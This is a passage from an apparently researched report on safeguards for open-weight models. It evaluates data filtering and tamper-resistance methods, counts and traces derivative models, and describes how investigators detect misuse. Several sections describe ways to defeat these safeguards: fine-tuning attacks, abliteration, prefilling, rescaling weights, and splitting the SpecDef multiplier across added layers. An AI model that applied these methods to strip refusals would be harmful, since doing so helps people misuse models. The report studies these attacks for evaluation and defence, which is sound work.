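When the model could not compare the four options, the strongly filtered version did no better than guessing. It did better in the multiple-choice format, perhaps because the options contain clues. On the full WMDP biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

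O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology papers themselves, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They attacked each model four times, twice by training all the weights and twice by training an adapter. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and the team reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This test is more relevant to most derivatives, whose makers aren't trying to remove safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning can erase refusals by accident, but here it did not supply knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

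#### When the user supplies the facts

The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

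How much this matters depends on who finds the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find and read the paper without the model. But a model can also search for itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

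O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information by adding biology papers rewritten to be full of errors to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the hazardous biology score. They suspect the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

#### The price of 10,000 steps

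The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Their attack used an existing collection of papers, so its result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to assemble truly dangerous data. A budget that counts only training steps omits the data, which may be the attacker's largest expense.

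### Results that depend on the attack settings

In 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues studied how durable safeguards for open-weight models are. Casper and colleagues cite their work as evidence that a safeguard can hold against one attack and fail against another, and that the result depends on the attacker's training settings. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because Qi's team and Che's team had both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

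*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the learning rate alone can matter when protected models are retrained. The table gives the average number of steps the models took to score above 60 percent on WMDP's biology questions. For models that never did, it gives the score after 510 steps.

| Model | Score before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
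|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safeguard | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 25.9% | Not reached: 55.8% | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached: 30.7% | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8% | – | Not reached: 47.6% | 126 |

Someone who tried only the lowest learning rate would conclude that TAR was almost unbreakable. At ten times that rate, it lasted 66 steps.

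The filtered model lasted longest at the highest rate. But it is a separate model, weaker than Llama, so some of its resistance may not come from filtering. The figure of 126 steps doesn't contradict the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different learning rates and stopping rules.

#### Nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* searched for good settings separately for each attack on each model, to make its results less dependent on one choice of settings. It tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one changed its internal representations while it ran. Each pair of model and attack had 40 trials, which makes 7,560 trials in total.

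They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pair, they kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could pick a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but whose knowledge score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent.

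For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The worst scores for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, the largest reduction among the five defended versions. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on general knowledge, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. A model that knows less also gives less specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, so TAR's apparent resistance may partly result from general damage to the model.

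In a second experiment, *TamperBench* applied seven defences to three models. On both models for which the paper gives this comparison, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut Llama's general-knowledge score to between 7 and 9 percent, and attackers could still raise its harmfulness score to an average of at least 0.70.

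Some defences did work against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster against this attack lowered the harmfulness score that Qwen3-8B reached afterwards from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning with an adapter, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any of the three models below 0.82. A developer could truthfully claim that Booster, tuned this way, protects Qwen3-8B against the weak attack, but the claim would be false if it left out the limits on the attack.

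*TamperBench* covers safeguards that rely on refusal, not those that rely on filtered training data. Its evidence on large models is also limited, though three attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion weights all reached scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

#### Attacks without training

TAR and SEAM protect a model against further training, but an attacker may not need any. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the refusals out of the weights, and prefilling writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. They tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these success rates on a set of harmful requests called BeaverTails:

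| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM fails against abliteration because it makes harmful training destroy the model, and abliteration involves no training. SEAM may still work as claimed against fine-tuning, but that is not enough for a developer who wants the model to keep refusing.

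The last column favors the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any of them complied. When they chose a single version in advance, using separate requests, the success rate was still 58 percent for SEAM but only 6 percent for TAR, about the same as with no attack. On this evidence, TAR resists abliteration much better than SEAM does. Results on another set of requests, HarmBench, are less clear, because the paper reports abliteration success rates against TAR of both 33 and 77 percent for what it describes as the same search.

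Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the safety training, which lowered the success of both attacks by 10 to 20 percent. This extends TAR's approach to one more kind of attack, but it doesn't show whether the safety training would withstand other kinds.

Companies that publish weights have reason to plan for their models to stop refusing harmful requests. Thinking Machines does so explicitly, and says refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight release.

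### Limits on slowing an attacker down

Better training methods might produce better safeguards, but two mathematical results from 2026 limit what a developer could promise. The first concerns safeguards that make a model slow to retrain.

In fine-tuning, the largest stable learning rate is roughly 1/L, where L measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. If L is very large, any step big enough to teach the model something also destabilizes training. A developer can raise L without changing the model's answers by multiplying part of a layer by a large number α and adding another layer that cancels the multiplication.

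Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a safeguard called SpecDef on this principle and applied it to five layers of an unlearned Llama model. With the multiplier α at 10,000, retraining wrecked the model at all five learning rates they tried, usually within about ten steps. Before retraining, multipliers from 1,000 to a billion changed the model's benchmark scores by at most one point.

However, an attacker who understands the safeguard can undo it by spreading the multiplication over several layers. If one layer becomes k layers, each needs to carry only the k-th root of α:

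α = α^(1/k) × α^(1/k) × … × α^(1/k)

With α at a million and k = 3, each layer multiplies by only 100. The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, while the developer has to raise α exponentially to keep up. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested this on a single protected layer:

| Layers added by the attacker | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model wrecked | Model wrecked | Model wrecked |
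| 1 | Retrained in 130 steps | Model wrecked | Model wrecked |
| 2 | Retrained in 80 steps | Retrained in 100 steps | Model wrecked |
| 3 | Retrained in 30 steps | Retrained in 30 steps | Retrained in 30 steps |

The pattern fits the formula. Retraining worked whenever the multiplier per layer was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more.

Protecting every layer increases the resources the attack needs. For a model with 360 million weights and α at 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large as the protected one. With α at ten million, the attacker's model was about ten times as large, but training it still took only 9.3 gigabytes of memory. The attacker may not need a model this large, because Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could combine the added layers with the ones they cancel.

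The same attack provably works on a broad class of safeguards that slow retraining by altering the weights. Such a safeguard could still prevent accidents, since a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service has no reason to remove the safeguard. But SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, harmless or not, and many people download open weights to fine-tune them.

#### Missing information and fast learning

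Filtering seems to escape this problem, because a model that never saw the dangerous text has nothing hidden to recover. But a model can lack a piece of knowledge and still be quick to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a very small example. Let a model have one weight, a, and answer a × x when given x, which is either 1 or −1. The "dangerous" answer is x itself. The developer publishes the model with a = 0, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is

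L(a) = ½ (a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the model is now always right. The published weight contained no information about the dangerous answer, but the model's structure made that answer easy to learn. A language model that has read general biology may be in a similar position with regard to the biology that a filter removed.

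Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also experimented on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that needs no training or data and leaves a model's answers unchanged, then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | Score on training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
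| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | – | 42.7% |

They conclude that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but the results suggest that scaling probably explains only part of it. Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions but only about 60 percent of it on new ones, which better measure what the model learned. With three runs each, the remaining 6 points are about two standard errors, so filtering likely has a real advantage.

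The comparison also uses the faster scaling for the filtered model but the original scaling for the unfiltered one. If rescaling can speed up the unfiltered model too, the true gap is larger. The 293 steps are a small fraction of the 10,000 in the original study.

In the last row of the table, rescaling alone made the unfiltered model learn as slowly as the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous text. This result is harder for defenders of filtering to answer, because it makes slow recovery weak evidence that knowledge is missing. Testers should try similar changes that take little compute before measuring how long a safeguard lasts, because attackers can make them too.

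### Facts and skills

Filtering has worked best on factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a specific laboratory finding appears in few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them is unlikely to guess it. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, needs no precise information and can come from almost anywhere in the training data. Two other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones.

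Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review. They think filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies or very narrow topics. This is not independent support, since Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*. The review also reports that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish the details of their filters, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a poor result comes from the filtering method or from how a company applied it.

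Programming is probably a bad candidate for data filtering. A developer could remove every worked example of an exploit, but the model would still learn how memory, browsers and networks function, because it needs that knowledge to write and repair ordinary software. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as an open question for this reason. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 also suggests that training for general software work can produce much of this skill. Removing enough data to prevent that might make the model bad at programming.

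Missing facts are easier to supply than missing skills, because a user can paste a protocol into a prompt, as the test with abstracts showed, but not years of programming practice. Filtering therefore suits facts that are both rare in the training data and hard to find elsewhere. Knowledge of biological weapons may meet both conditions better than most subjects, because the most dangerous details are not on the open web. WMDP doesn't test such details, since its questions are deliberately harmless.

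Model size could also affect how well filtering works. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental results, which a developer could filter out of the training data, but warns that a capable model may work out what was removed. *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle this because its models were too weak to work out much, scoring about 44 percent on a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25 percent. A proper test would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the filter, which few organisations could afford.

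### Refuting and supporting a claim after release

Outside testers can refute a claim of tamper resistance with one successful attack within the stated budget, and the result remains valid for every copy already downloaded.

Failed attacks are evidence of resistance only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, and only up to the budgets they used. Even within those limits, some attacks may work. Suppose a tester tries 40 settings, chosen at random from all those within the budget, and none succeeds. If 7.2 percent of the settings worked, there would still be a 5 percent chance of this result (0.928^40 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't confidently rule out that about 7 percent work. In that case, an attacker who tried 100 random settings would almost certainly find one that worked (1 − 0.928^100 > 0.999). Real attackers also learn from their own and each other's failures, so they may need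 fewer attempts.

Testers learn more when the developer also publishes an unprotected version of the same model. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models together, which allowed Rosati, Carbo and colleagues to challenge the result a year later. With only the filtered model, outsiders could not have told whether the filter made it slow to learn or it would have been slow anyway. A company may be reluctant to publish an unprotected version of a dangerous model, but it could give one to a government institute.

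Testing a model against many fine-tuning attacks covers only some of the ways people modify open weights. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against hostile uses of merging, quantization or pruning (deleting some of the weights). For instance, someone might restore a filtered model's missing biology knowledge by merging the model with an unfiltered relative, without any further training. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would not rule that out.

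## Counting, tracing and sampling modified models

People can modify open weights in more ways than anyone could test in advance, but many publish the result, usually on Hugging Face. Researchers can count these public derivatives, work out which model each one came from, and test a sample.

### Family trees

Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent in a tag and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and used the declared parents to build family trees. One tree, for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 147 members in five generations. The original model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children.

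Most families are broad rather than deep. The study recorded 191,072 fine-tuning links and 40,922 chains of two such links, so about 21 percent of the fine-tunes came from a model that was itself a recorded fine-tune. A few families reached nearly 40 generations. The study also found 119.8 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent), or an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tune (2 × 119.8 million / 191,072). A few parents with thousands of fine-tunes raise that average, and a fault in one of them could pass directly to thousands of models.

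Laufer and colleagues also compared the tags of related models. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, the opposite of what random changes would produce, because people who fine-tune tend to make the same changes. They list fewer languages, often only English, and tend to replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. The licence changed in 15 percent of the parent-child links. But tags only record how people describe their models, so a multilingual model tagged as English can still answer in other languages.

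A model card, the main document about a model, describes its purpose, training and risks. About 67 percent of the models had one, with a median length of roughly 240 words. Derivatives' cards were on average about half as long as those of the models they were built from, and about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording typical of automatically generated text. A tester may have to ask the maker of a third-generation fine-tune what data went into it.

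### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025, and its autumn 2026 survey put the number above 3 million. The number of derivatives is less certain. Constellation Research quotes an earlier Hugging Face report from 2026 that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. The autumn survey gave 170,000 for Qwen. The two Qwen figures are consistent, since Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day and would have needed about three months to make up the difference.

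Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, was more than 300,000. The company may have counted models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope, or derivatives of derivatives that name only their immediate parent.

Lambert and Brand (2026) used a stricter rule in *The ATOM Report*. They counted a derivative only if it declared a parent among about 1,500 well-known language models and had more than five downloads, and they excluded copies merely converted to run on a home computer. By this rule, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. Testing only Qwen derivatives would therefore have covered more than two-thirds of the new derivatives counted that month. The count still included some junk, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly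 to spam.

### What people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models and 97.6 percent of all downloads. They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in total, and paid annotators to record how each was made. These models accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads.

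In this smaller group, quantized models received 12.2 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8 percent in 2024. Merged models received 1.3 percent, down from 3.8 percent in 2023. Merges that only a few people wanted would not appear in the group, so the figures cover only popular models.

Among models published in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded, with 2.8 percent of downloads. Three organisations that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats together had more than 22 percent. Many users therefore run a converted copy rather than the developer's original file.

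### Models advertised as having their refusals removed

Several studies have counted the models whose makers advertise that they no longer refuse. The results depend heavily on the method.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the study started from a small labelled set and used machine learning on a graph of related models to find the others.

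10a Labs made its own count for January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything from 15 known producers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 percent.

| What GPT-5 accepted | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with refusals removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing refusals | 178 |
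| Total | 12,360 |

The total of 12,360 therefore includes some datasets and many copies. 10a Labs counted repositories, its term for pages on the site, rather than distinct sets of weights. It also did not check GPT-5's decisions by hand, so nobody knows how many entries are wrong or how many models the search missed. The average is fewer than 500 entries a month, including copies, although the earlier study found 872 in one month. The two studies probably used different criteria for what to count, and some models may have disappeared from the site between them.

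Both agree that the number of modified models grew. In 10a Labs' data, producers made about 89 original models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a tool automated most of the work. 10a Labs also cites a count of 8,608 from September 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel put the number for gpt-oss alone in the "hundreds" but don't explain how it was counted.

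The label is an advertisement, not a test result. In the study behind the figure of 8,608, models with the label complied with only 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. Other models may have lost their refusals by accident, and a search for models advertised this way would miss them.

### Tracing a model's parents

When testers find a fault in a model, they can use its lineage to decide which derivatives to test next. The easiest way to trace lineage is to look up the parent model each uploader declared, but uploaders don't have to declare one, and Hugging Face does not verify what they declare. Laufer and colleagues could include only declared links, and they treated two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families because each had its own base model.

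Some people also have reasons to lie about a model's origins. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two kinds of deception in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. Someone who has stolen a model may prune it or fine-tune it several times to hide where it came from. Someone else may claim credit for a successful model by presenting a close relative, such as a copy of its grandparent, as its parent.

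#### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. If the two models have weights w₁, w₂, … and v₁, v₂, …, the distance between them is

√((w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + …)

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees of seven or nine models each. They recovered every link in every tree by joining the models whose weights were closest. But the distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which is the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, estimates the direction from the shape of each model's weight distribution.

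Comparing weights also has limits that a better formula would not remove. It requires models with matching architectures, and it can miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two may not have similar weights.

Shang and colleagues propose a more elaborate check for disputes over whether one particular model descends from another. They take the difference between the two models' weights, add it to the parent's starting weights and treat the result as a third model. If the child descends from the parent, what the child kept and what the third model contains should together account for the parent's knowledge. They prove that descent requires this match, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against a claimed parent than a match is in its favour. The check also requires the parent's starting weights, which few developers publish.

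#### Comparing likelihoods

Ogawa and colleagues' own method needs only the log-likelihood of a given text, not the model's weights. The log-likelihood rises with the probability the model assigns to the text. Fine-tuning on mathematics raises the log-likelihood of the mathematical training examples, and the model's descendants inherit much of that increase.

In an invented example, someone fine-tunes a base model R on mathematics to get A, then fine-tunes A on translation to get B. The table shows how log-likelihood changes between pairs of models. The score is the largest gain minus the second-largest gain or the size of the largest loss, whichever is greater.

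| Possible parent → child | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R → A | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A → B | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R → B | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

A true parent and child differ by one round of training, so a single gain stands out. A program picks the tree with the highest total score, here R → A → B. The researchers measured how often each method identified the right parent.

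| Method | With the training examples | With similar examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Call every model a child of the base model | 32% | 32% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62% | 51% |
| Likelihood scores, as above | 74% | 56% |
| Likelihoods, matching the tasks each model has learned | 84% | 50% |

An outsider rarely has the training examples, so the right-hand column is more realistic. At the average accuracy of 56 percent per link, tracing a model back three generations would succeed only about 18 percent of the time if errors were independent. On trees descended from Llama-3.1-8B, using the scores without the training examples gave the right parent only 23 percent of the time, which is worse than calling every model a child of the base.

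The method would be harder to apply to real model families because it assumes that the tester knows the base model and every training task, and that no intermediate model is missing. It also cannot handle merges, which have more than one parent. When the researchers had to infer the base model too, they identified it correctly for 22 of the 25 trees with the training examples and for 15 without them. For derivatives that anyone can download, comparing weights is the better way to find relatives, even if it remains uncertain which model descends from which. Likelihoods are more useful when a company offers a derivative only through an API, provided that the API returns them.

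### What 300 tests can show

Suppose there are 10,000 public derivatives of some model. A tester picks 300 at random, gives each a safety test with a fixed pass mark, and all 300 pass. If 1 percent of the population would fail, the chance of this result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the sample size. In a population of 10,000, a 1 percent failure rate would still mean about 100 failing models.

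The bound holds only if the models are selected at random. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) analysed the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 models on Hugging Face and reported a 2 percent margin of error, a calculation that is valid only for a random sample. The most downloaded models may be safer or more dangerous than the rest, and a larger sample of popular models would not show which.

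The bound also assumes that the test never misses a failing model. If the test catches only 80 percent of them, the bound rises from 1 to 1.25 percent, or about 125 models.

Copies also complicate sampling, because a model with 50 repackaged copies is much more likely to be drawn than one with none. In 10a Labs' count, copies made up about 70 percent of the originals and copies combined. Drawing 300 entries from a site gives a valid estimate of the failure rate for entries, but not for distinct models. To estimate the rate for distinct models, a tester has to group the copies first, which requires some of the lineage methods above. Grouping also loses information, because a quantized copy can behave differently from its parent.

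#### The worst model

Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 derivatives gives expert help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, the tester would need to examine 9,500 models. Even if there were ten such models, the tester would need to examine about 2,600 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

If the tester gives each model a score instead of a pass or fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of derivatives score higher than the highest-scoring model in the sample. But that 1 percent could be slightly or vastly more dangerous. A low failure rate is reassuring about accidents, where the harm grows with the number of faulty models in use, but much less so about deliberate misuse, because a malicious user needs only one suitable model and can search for it by name.

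### Weighting by downloads

A tester could instead give heavily downloaded models a higher chance of selection, to estimate the share of downloads that go to failing models. That share can be very different from the share of models that fail.

Suppose 100 popular derivatives receive 90 percent of downloads and all pass. The other 9,900 share the remaining 10 percent, and a tenth of them fail, with the same average number of downloads as the ones that pass. Then

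failing share of models = 990 / 10,000 = 9.9 percent

failing share of downloads = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent

The first figure describes what people publish, while the second is closer to what an ordinary user is likely to get. With real download figures, the two samples would look very different. Longpre and colleagues counted about 1.03 million models with few downloads, which together accounted for 2.4 percent of all downloads. An equal-chance sample of 300 would include about 164 of these models, and a download-weighted sample would include about seven.

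Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software downloads some small models repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to all its customers. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other developers combined. Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by removing repeated downloads, but they still call the figures a proxy. Someone planning an attack needs only one download, so weighting by downloads gives their choice of model almost no influence on the result.

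### Copies that no sample includes

A sample supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from. 10a Labs did not cover ModelScope, the Chinese site Gitee, private repositories or files that people pass directly to each other. Testers could add the public sites to their list, but not a copy on a company's server or a criminal's computer, because they don't know it exists.

More testing of public models does not reduce this uncertainty. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 public derivatives fail, and there are also 2,000 private ones. If all the private ones pass, the overall failure rate is 0.8 percent. If they all fail, it is

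(100 + 2,000) / 12,000 = 17.5 percent

The number of private copies is unknown too. Most may be harmless business tools that their owners keep private for commercial reasons. But someone who has trained a model to commit a crime has a strong reason not to publish it, so the public sample cannot represent the private copies.

### A standing programme of tests

A single sample would soon be out of date, because one family gains about 6,000 derivatives a month. A public institute could draw 300 new derivatives every month and test each one alongside its parent. This would let it estimate how often fine-tuning, quantization or merging weakens refusals, and whether the problem is getting worse. With a failure rate near 10 percent, the difference between two months' rates would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the institute could detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent but not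 one from 10 to 12.

The institute should sample rare groups separately. Imagine that 100 of 10,000 derivatives advertise that their refusals are gone. A plain sample of 300 would include about three of them, too few to say anything about the group. The institute could instead test 50 of them, and 250 of the rest, then weight each group by its true size. If 80 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second failed, the overall rate would be

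0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8 percent

Some of the selected models will be too large to run or will have broken files. The institute should report these as untested rather than drop them. If 30 of 300 models don't run and the other 270 pass, the failure rate in the sample could be from 0 to 10 percent. The cost of testing most of the others should be manageable, since half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with at most about 406 million weights, which an ordinary computer can run. Derivatives of the largest models would use up most of the budget and are also the most likely to have dangerous skills.

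The institute would need to search separately for the worst public models, checking those with suspicious descriptions and those derived from models already known to be dangerous. It could not add the results to the monthly average, because it would have picked these models for being suspicious. Neither the search nor the sample would include private copies, so testers still have to modify the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and estimate what somebody else could have made.

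## Observing misuse and acting on findings when copies cannot be recalled

Investigators have to rely on traces of use to learn what attackers are doing with a model, because neither a sample of public derivatives nor a tester's own modified copy shows this. The number of traces depends on who runs the weights.

### What a host can see

A company that hosts a model receives every request and knows which account sent it. It can search the logs it keeps, link several accounts to one group, and close those accounts. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk…* (2026) notes that Anthropic also screens queries automatically for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons.

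In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and over about ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It could also estimate how much of the work the model had done, because it had logs of the requests and answers. Outsiders could not check that estimate without those logs. A host also chooses which cases to publish, and it cannot report misuse it doesn't notice.

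### What investigators can learn about open weights

Somebody who runs a model on their own machine sends nothing to its developer. Investigators then depend on files attackers leave behind, recovered programs, traces in the victim's network, and the records of any other company that hosted the model.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. The security company found that a group it calls Vapor Panda had used DeepSeek and another commercial language model with ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents through a break-in. ARTEX works with any model, so finding it would not have been enough to show that the group used DeepSeek. But the attackers' server intermittently exposed its files, and according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*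 (2026), CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it. The group had targeted more than 200 organisations. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them.

Attackers who use a DeepSeek model may not have downloaded it, since DeepSeek and other companies also offer its models through APIs. The same uncertainty applies to a series of intrusions at South Korean banks. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm Zscaler examined the attacker's workspace, which contained prompts from August 4 to October 4. The attacker used DeepSeek for the first pass at a target and GLM to check that work for gaps, and also had workspaces for the hosted tools Claude Code, Codex and Grok. IntelFusions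 does not say which version of GLM the attacker used or where it ran. If a company hosted it, that company may have logs. Otherwise, the workspace may be the only evidence.

Investigators usually learn less from traces in a victim's network. In October 2026, Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX for an attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute but no model name. An ordinary script can work that fast. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, the security firm Huntress found its data consistent with an AI agent but described the activity it saw as scripted tooling steered by an operator.

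Investigators who recover malware can identify both the AI model it uses and the company hosting that model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, analysed malware that attackers had emailed to government bodies. The malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API. Hugging Face could therefore look for the accounts involved, much as Anthropic could with Claude. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, no hosting company would have had records of their use.

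| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a developer or another host | Requests, answers, accounts and dates | What the user did with the answers |
| Files from the attacker's machine | Model name, prompts and targets | Who else uses the model this way |
| Traces in the victim's network | Timing and methods | Which model, or whether there was one |
| A recovered program | The model or service it contacts | How often attackers used it |
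| Download counts | Interest in a model | Who downloaded it and why |

Download counts cannot expose an attack at all, because an attacker's download looks like anyone else's.

These differences distort any comparison of published cases. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article, cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as saying that, according to public information, closed models rather than open ones are the cause of most existing attacks. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. If hosts detect and publish 40 of the first group and investigators can identify the model in 5 of the second, attackers will seem to use hosted models eight times as often. Attackers may prefer hosted models, which are more capable, but the published cases cannot show how strong that preference is.

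### The dispute over GLM-5.3

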